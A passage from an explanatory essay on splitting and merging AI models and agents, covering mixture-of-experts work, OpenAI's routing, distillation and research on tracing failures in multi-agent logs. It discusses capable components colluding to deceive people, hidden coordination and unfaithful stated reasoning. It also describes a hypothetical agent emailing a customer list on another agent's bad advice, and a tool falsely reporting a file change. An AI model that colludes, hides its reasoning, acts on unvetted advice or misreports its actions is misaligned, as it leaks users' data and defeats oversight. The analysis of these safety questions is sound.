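Developers can also put parts of the specialists side by side in a mixture-of-experts network. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, trained three copies of Llama-2 7B separately on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. In each layer, they kept the feedforward blocks of the three specialists and the original model as four experts. They averaged the remaining weights, such as those for attention, and added a router that normally sends each token through two experts. They then trained the combined network on 80 billion tokens of mixed data.

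| Model | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 8.6 | 16.8 | 37.4 | 40.7 |
| Llemma 7B, a mathematics specialist | 28.0 | 33.5 | 17.2 | 32.1 |
| CodeLlama 7B, a code specialist | 8.1 | 36.3 | 22.2 | 37.9 |
| Ordinary network trained on the same data | 18.3 | 25.8 | 39.6 | 44.5 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 27.4 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 47.9 |

The combined model came close to the specialists in their own fields and did far better outside them. But it is larger than the ordinary network, so the last two rows don't isolate the benefit of training the experts separately. A fairer comparison is with a mixture of experts trained as one network throughout, which used slightly more computation and averaged 47.3, only 0.6 points below the combined model. The main advantage of separate training seems to be practical, since the machines need to communicate less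 and a failure stops only one of the training runs.

The subjects didn't stay fully separate afterwards. The router sent many tokens from mathematics problems to the code expert and the original model. Without an added penalty for uneven use, it hardly used the code expert.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) kept the components more separate in *FlexOlmo*, which they designed to let organisations contribute to a model without handing over their data. Each organisation takes the same public model, freezes it, and trains a new expert alongside it on private data. It also trains a list of numbers that the router uses to determine when to use this expert. Because every expert is trained alongside the same frozen model, developers can combine the experts in one network without any joint training, and can also delete one. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing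 news but changed little on other tasks.

This is close to a module in the software sense, and the frozen model works like an agreed interface. In a test with four experts, a version that skipped training with the frozen model averaged 38.8, compared with 46.7 for one that included it.

Firm boundaries have drawbacks, however. With some extra training for the router, the four-expert model scored 47.8. A network trained on all the data together scored 51.5 with twice the computation, but only 46.3 with the same computation and half the data. The larger version with eight experts scored 17.2 on code, below the code expert's 21.0 on its own. Running several experts also takes more computation. A three-expert version needed 2.5 times as much per token as an ordinary model with 7 billion weights.

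### From a team of agents to one model

A team of agents can also become a single agent, and this may require no training if the agents differ only by prompt. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes turning a decomposer, a solver and a verifier into three skills of one agent, which reduces three model calls to one. It gives three conditions for a faithful conversion: the agents can take turns without losing information, none of them has private information, and all use the same model. A team fails the second condition if its payment agent sees card numbers that are hidden from its support agent.

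In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single student model on reasoning from debates among five copies of a model. They kept reasoning that led to the right answer, especially where a copy had corrected itself after criticism. In one version, another model scored each step of the student's reasoning.

The student models improved by 4.8 per cent on average and did only slightly worse than the debate. Gains averaged 4 to 6 per cent on the kind of task used in training and 1 to 3 per cent on others. The students were smaller than the debaters, so some of the gain may come from learning from larger models and not from the debate. Luo and colleagues tested reasoning but not tool use or memory, so their results don't show that one model could replace a team that searches documents and updates records.

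### Splitting off a small model

To split off a small model, a developer collects examples of one task, has the large model complete them, discards the bad results and fine-tunes the small model on the rest. This leaves the large model unchanged, so the split is easier to undo than splitting a software service off from a monolith.

The new model may lose abilities outside the task it was trained for. In the Branch-Train-MiX experiment, training on mathematics raised the score on school mathematics problems from 14.7 to 39.5 but lowered the score on a trivia test from 58.5 to 37.1. This loss hardly matters if the component receives only mathematics problems.

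The usual reason for splitting is cost. Suppose the bookshop pays 0.5p to sort each customer email with a general model. A small model would cost 0.05p per email, plus £2,000 to train and test. It would pay for itself after about 444,000 emails (£2,000/£0.0045). If the general model's price halved, it would take a million emails. A small bookshop might never receive that many, though a bank might in a short time.

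A separate small model doesn't always save computation. Chatbots have often used one for side jobs, such as deciding whether a question needs a web search. That model has to process the conversation from the beginning, although the main model already has it in its key-value cache. DeepSeek-V4 therefore gives these jobs to the main model. A special token after the user's text triggers each job, and some of the jobs can run at the same time. DeepSeek also no longer has to maintain the extra model.

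### OpenAI's router

A company can use a router to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one. If the expensive model costs ten times as much per question and only a fifth of questions need it, perfect routing cuts the average cost per question from 10 times the cheap model's cost to 2.8 times (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10). Real routers make mistakes, and when one sends a hard question to the cheap model, the user gets a worse answer and no error message.

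OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them based on the conversation's type and difficulty, the tools it needed and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models manually. It also planned to integrate these abilities into a single model "in the near future".

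Within a week of GPT-5's launch, Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported users' complaints but suggested routing might still be the future of AI. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant the default for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, and stopped routing their harder questions to a reasoning model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presented this as a way to save money. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* put more weight on users' impatience with slow answers.

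OpenAI still used routing in GPT-5.5. Instant could pass a request to the Thinking model, and users could turn this switching off. In August 2026, OpenAI made the two models more alike in tone and behaviour, so that asking for more effort would feel less like changing models. According to *ChatGPT Models Explained* (Leviim, 2026), automatic switching ended for Plus and Pro subscribers on 14 September, and GPT-6 became the default in October. ChatGPT users choose how much GPT-6 thinks. Programmers who use OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* request one model and set its effort from low to max.

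OpenAI has therefore carried out much of its plan, in that a setting now partly replaces the choice between models. The product still contains several models, however. Since September, for example, ChatGPT's voice model has been able to call on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions, according to OpenAI's release notes (2026). A single model name is also only an interface, so outsiders can't tell from it how many sets of weights are behind it.

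DeepSeek has published more about how to build a single model with several levels of effort. For DeepSeek-V4, it trained separate specialists for different levels, with different penalties for long answers, and combined them into one model with three modes. Users can therefore choose a level of effort within one model, whereas OpenAI first sold this as a choice between models.

### When customers can copy the service

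Anyone who can use an AI model can collect its outputs and train another model on them, without needing its weights, its training data or an explanation of how it works. A customer of the bookshop's pricing service could also record thousands of prices and work out the discount rules, but with most software, someone still has to write the replacement. An AI model's outputs can be used directly as training material, so its interface exposes much of what makes the model valuable, even though it hides how the model works.

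Companies can forbid distillation in their contracts, limit how much each customer uses, or show only part of the output. Outsiders usually get text without the probabilities for every token, so they can't use the strongest forms of distillation. In Liang and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning on correct answers alone kept only 10.7 per cent of the specialists' improvement. But that experiment tried to pass small improvements to an already strong model, so a developer with a weaker model may gain much more.

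OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models in breach of its terms. Distillation is standard, as reports from NVIDIA and others show, but those companies mostly distil specialists they trained themselves. DeepSeek has also published its use of its own specialists, which is no evidence either way about whether it used OpenAI's models. To find out how much distilling another company's models helps, a developer would have to train the same model with and without that company's outputs, and no company has an obvious reason to publish the comparison.

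The risk of copying gives companies a reason not to sell their best components separately. A firm with an excellent chemistry model could sell access to it and risk competitors training their own models on its outputs, or use it only inside a finished product. Customers can copy a finished product's outputs too, but they see fewer of the intermediate results. This makes AI less likely to develop the open market of specialised services that the history of software might suggest.

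### Divided development and a unified product

The specialist method lets developers build parts separately and combine them into one model, roughly as Parnas's blending tool was meant to do for modules. The Beam developers, for example, trained and evaluated two experts independently, then delivered one model. Letting teams work independently was one of the original reasons for dividing software. AI companies can divide work this way and still deliver a single model, so counting the models in a finished product would not reveal the division.

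Specialist models can change independently only until a developer combines them. A programmer who changes one of Parnas's modules can recombine the code and expect the other modules to work as before. A developer who improves a mathematics specialist has to repeat at least some of the distillation, then check whether the combined model has become worse at something else.

Past choices seem to constrain AI developers less than software developers in some respects. Liang and colleagues combined six specialists in 164 training steps, plus 10 more for the second round, which is far less work than training a new model. Some software companies have also undone their earlier choices by returning to monoliths, but their programmers had to rewrite the code.

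This freedom depends on which base model each specialist started from. Two companies whose specialists come from different bases can't usefully average the weights, and they may have trouble with token-by-token distillation. They can still train a new model on text from both, if each allows it, but will probably lose more. Hopkins and colleagues point out that if a supplier changes the base, a company downstream may be unable to undo the effect by adjusting its own component, and may have to find another supplier.

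Combining models is also easier than separating them. No one can recover the original twelve specialists from Solar Open 2's final weights. The developers can return to the specialists only if they kept copies, and those copies won't include anything the combined model learned afterwards. FlexOlmo's experts are easy to remove because Shi and colleagues planned for this before training began.

Much of a deployed system is outside the model weights. If the bookshop replaces its support and payment models with one combined model, the two databases remain separate, and its programmers still have to rewrite the prompts and tests. They also have to decide which permissions the new model gets, because the old payment model could issue refunds, the old support model couldn't, and permissions can't be usefully averaged.

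## Whether boundaries make AI components inspectable and contain their failures

The bookshop's old support model couldn't issue refunds, because a program outside the model blocked such requests. Developers can enforce a limit like this without understanding the model, which makes it one of the better reasons to expect some safety from dividing AI. Most designers of agent teams seem to divide AI for other reasons. In *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) reviewed 106 papers and found that designers paid most attention to whether the system did its job. The designers' most common reason for choosing a design was to get better code, so if these systems are also easier to inspect, that is mostly a by-product.

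### Opaque parts in a transparent system

Drexler treats opacity as normal in deep learning and thinks it unwise to plan on being able to read a network's internals. He argues that people can still understand and control the whole system because they decide what goes into each component and what it is for.

Part of the argument is that a component can't pass on information it never had, "regardless of how internal communications are encoded". For example, a component that had learned physics without any language couldn't work out a Wikipedia article. A developer who knows what data each component has received, in training and in use, therefore knows some of what each message can't contain without decoding it.

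Drexler also expects components to have limited skills. Developers want to save computation, so training should leave out abilities that a component doesn't need. A vision system, for example, won't be able to prove theorems. A component that trains with a good outside tool won't develop its own version of the tool, so people can see when it uses that ability. If a system that organises food production calls a food delivery service, there is no reason to worry, but a call to a service for making neurotoxins could trigger a warning.

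Engineers can test components separately, and diverse components can criticise each other's answers. A common objection is that very capable systems would collude to deceive people, but Drexler argues that collusion gets harder when there are more systems, when they differ more in knowledge and roles, and when they keep no memory from one problem to the next. A group of untrusted components might then be more trustworthy than any of its members. He says these measures reduce the problem of controlling general agents but don't solve it.

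Several of these premises fit language models badly. A model trained on much of the web has already been trained on Wikipedia, so the argument about missing information applies to the bookshop's customer records but not to general knowledge. A model that summarises contracts can usually also write code and do some arithmetic without a calculator. A general model trained on information about both food and poisons may not need to call a service that someone could monitor. Agents that run on the same weights aren't diverse, and can make the same mistake without colluding. The condition about memory fits better, since developers control what information a model keeps between calls.

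### What closer integration takes away

Rohin Shah replied that these advantages depend on keeping the services separate. As developers integrate them more closely, it gets harder to interpret the system, work out what a particular service doesn't know, and notice malicious behaviour. Shah left open that an integrated system could be safe, since it might still specialise in limited tasks and make no long-term plans, but worried about networks that develop goals of their own during training.

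Integration can remove some boundaries and leave others. In Waymo's driving system, engineers can't easily read the vectors that the jointly trained parts exchange, but a separate checking layer still limits what the car does. Shah's objection is strong against claims about what happens between jointly trained parts, but weaker against limits on what the whole system can do.

A later online discussion compared Drexler's services with language models that reason in text. One writer thought the important differences were joint training and long stretches of free text, which allow hidden coordination and thinking that goes well beyond one small task. Another replied that free text is a kind of memory, and that software that accumulates a lot of memory tends to fail. That commenter considered current models fairly safe because people can read this memory, and expected more danger from values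 hidden inside the network's layers. But readable text helps only if it reflects what produced the decision, and training pressure can make a model's stated reasoning less informative.

### A reader without email and an agent with it

Suppose the bookshop has one agent that reads documents from suppliers and another that sends emails. The first agent has no email access. It misunderstands a supplier's new terms and advises the second agent, "Send them our customer list so that they can ship directly." The second agent has both the list and an email account, and it emails the list to the supplier.

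One boundary in this story worked, because the mail server rejects any program without a password and the reader didn't have one. Credentials, sandboxes (closed environments for running programs) and network limits all restrict access in this way. They work on AI components just as they do on ordinary services, because conventional software enforces them regardless of how the model was trained or what it tries to do. They can still fail if that software has a bug or someone sets the permissions wrongly.

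A second kind of boundary limits the flow of information. The bookshop could allow the reader only three replies: accept, reject or ask a person. Such a reply carries at most log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits, while a message of 200 tokens, at up to 17 bits each, can carry about 3,400. Limited to these replies, the reader couldn't have mentioned the customer list, but it also couldn't have explained an unusual clause in the terms, and "accept" may still be the wrong answer. Free text has the further problem that data and instructions arrive in one channel.

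Training can also carry information across a boundary. If a developer fine-tuned the reader on old customer emails, it may have memorised some addresses, and revoking its access to the customer database won't remove them. A conventional service keeps data only where its code stores it, so a programmer can find the data and delete it.

The third kind of boundary limits function, or what a component can do. A pricing service has no code that could write a persuasive email. The reader agent probably began as a general model, so it can write one and leave another agent to send it. Software engineers call a version of this problem the "confused deputy", a program that misuses its permissions on behalf of a program that lacks them. In ordinary software, a programmer can list the requests that the deputy accepts, but there is no such list for an agent that takes advice in English.

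| Boundary | Ordinary service | Document reader |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The mail server refuses it | The mail server refuses it |
| Information flow | Sends fields that a programmer chose | Can put anything it has read or memorised into its advice |
| Function | Does what its code does | Has many abilities nobody asked for, and can influence agents with other permissions |

So the shop has to consider what the two agents can do together. If the email agent had also lacked access to the customer list, the same bad advice would have done little harm. Access limits contain damage well when the dangerous action needs a permission that no agent in the chain has. They are much less effective against a plausible falsehood, such as the false records that passed every automatic check in Santos's tax system, because the agents have permission to pass on information.

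### Finding the step that went wrong

When a conventional program fails, it often stops at the fault with an error message. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can instead fail silently, and the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later. If dividing AI into components makes it easier to inspect, people or models should be able to find that decision in the messages between agents. Researchers call this "failure attribution".

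*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls a step decisive if correcting it, and then continuing correctly from there, would turn a failed run into a successful one. It attributes the failure to the earliest decisive step and the agent that took it. The paper's dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems. Three experts needed about 84 hours to label them and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. The highest accuracy language models achieved was 53.5 per cent in identifying the agent and 14.2 per cent in identifying the step.

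Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* that newer models are considerably better. They tested models on part of the same set, whose short logs average about 9 steps and long ones about 29.

| Model | Short logs, agent | Short logs, step | Long logs, agent | Long logs, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
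| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives the original study's step scores as 25.5 per cent on the short logs and 8.8 per cent on the long ones. Every long-log score in the table is a multiple of 1/28, so that test probably had only 28 logs, and small differences between models mean little. Still, even the best model missed the faulty step in about six out of ten long logs.

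Naming the agent responsible for a failure is easier than naming the step, partly because there are fewer agents than steps. The long logs involve 5.7 agents on average. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8 per cent of these logs but the right step in only 6.9 per cent, so it often named the right agent but the wrong step. Knowing only the agent might be enough for a company that wants to replace it, but is much less useful to an engineer who has to correct a prompt.

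Some of the difficulty comes from incomplete records. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that this prevents developers from reliably assigning blame in at least 21 per cent of the cases. They recorded inputs, outputs, tool calls and system designs for 220 other failures. A model that could search all these records identified the right agent 66 per cent of the time and the right step 30 per cent of the time. Without the inputs and system designs, those figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent. Re-running the system from suspicious steps raised the figure for steps to 33 per cent.

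One of the three systems in that study, SWE-Agent, is a single agent with planning and tool-use modules. Given the full records, the model found the faulty step in 29.6 per cent of SWE-Agent's failures and in 30.6 and 30.8 per cent for the two multi-agent systems. The tasks were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the similar rates don't suggest that dividing work between agents makes a bad decision easier to find.

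### High scores for the wrong reasons

*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the single-agent runs in another set of failures, Who&When Pro, because attribution on them was "nearly saturated". This suggests that single agents are much easier to diagnose, but the failures are artificial. According to *ReCast* (2026), the 12,326 failures were produced by putting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed. This gives a clear right answer, but an artificial error can leave traces that a natural one wouldn't.

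Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked for such traces. They trained a simple classifier that was given each step separately, so it couldn't compare steps. It found the error in all 311 runs of a text-game agent called ALFAgent and, when given only the agent's reasoning, in 95.2 per cent of 3,276 runs of another system. In ALFAgent, the recorded reasoning also stopped right after the planted error. Small language models fine-tuned on the labels scored almost 100 per cent, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps.

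GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which had no such training, scored 56 to 59 per cent on the same runs. When Xu and Gao removed the agent's reasoning from the logs, these models' scores fell by 42 to 46 points. So readable reasoning can greatly help an inspector. The effect may be smaller for natural mistakes, because the planted errors came from an extra instruction in the prompt, which the agent's reasoning may have reflected unusually clearly.

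Drexler suggested in 2019 that deep learning could help people find out what an opaque representation contains. Zheng and colleagues tried something similar by training a simple classifier, or probe, on the internal states of small open models as they read the logs. With a Qwen model of 7 billion weights, the probe found the faulty step in 47.6 per cent of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3 per cent. The researchers conclude that the model's internal states contain information that its answers leave out. The probe might also have learned where in a log mistakes tend to occur, and *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* identifies position as the main confound in such tests. In Xu and Gao's audit of a different set, a probe found 77.8 per cent of planted errors but only 30.9 per cent of natural ones, well below GPT-4.1's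 54.5 per cent.

### When experts blame different steps

Even experts often disagree about which step was at fault. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts separately marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16.2 per cent were marked by all three experts and 56.1 per cent by only one. For example, one expert might think the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepts their decision to start by writing code.

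The researchers conclude that many failures have no single faulty step, and that earlier tests underrate models by marking reasonable answers wrong. They asked models for several opinions, used these to rank the suspect steps, and compared that ranking with the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the short logs and 0.44 on the long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. Both scores are far better than chance, but the long logs were still hard, so the way researchers mark answers is only part of the problem.

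The experts who worked with Chen and colleagues agreed more often than the annotators in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), who classified failures by type and stage. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps before discussing their answers. The annotators started at about 0.3 to 0.4 on a similar scale. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but Chen and colleagues had a rule that settles many disputes: if a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, that agent is to blame.

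This rule is a small specification of the kind missing from the captioning system with the imaginary blender. Boundaries make it easier to identify which component is at fault if someone has written down what each component must do and which mistakes it must catch. Otherwise, an inspector can see every message and still have no agreed way to decide which one was wrong.

### People reading the logs

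Two small experiments tested people rather than models. In *DiLLS* (2026), 12 developers each spent up to 20 minutes on a failed run of a system with five agents. They found an average of 2.25 problems with the plain log and 3.67 with a tool that summarised the run in layers, from the overall plan down to single operations. Three people examined each case under each condition, and all three found the same problem 20 per cent of the time with the plain log and 58 per cent with the summaries. There was no list of the true faults to check against, so some of that agreement may come from reading the same summary.

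*AgentStepper* (2026) gave students and doctoral researchers 12 minutes to find a known bug in the ordinary code around a coding agent, so their answers could be checked. Those with raw logs succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts, and those with an interactive debugger in 6 of 10. The study used single agents, so people can have trouble following a log even when nothing passes between agents.

In one of the two cases, a tool reported that it had changed a file when it hadn't. Anyone relying on the messages would have believed it, but the debugger saved the state of the files after every tool call, so its users could see that nothing had changed. The bookshop could keep a similar record at its mail server, which would show that the customer list went out and which agent sent it, regardless of what either agent wrote. Someone would still have to read the messages to learn that the idea came from the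 document reader.
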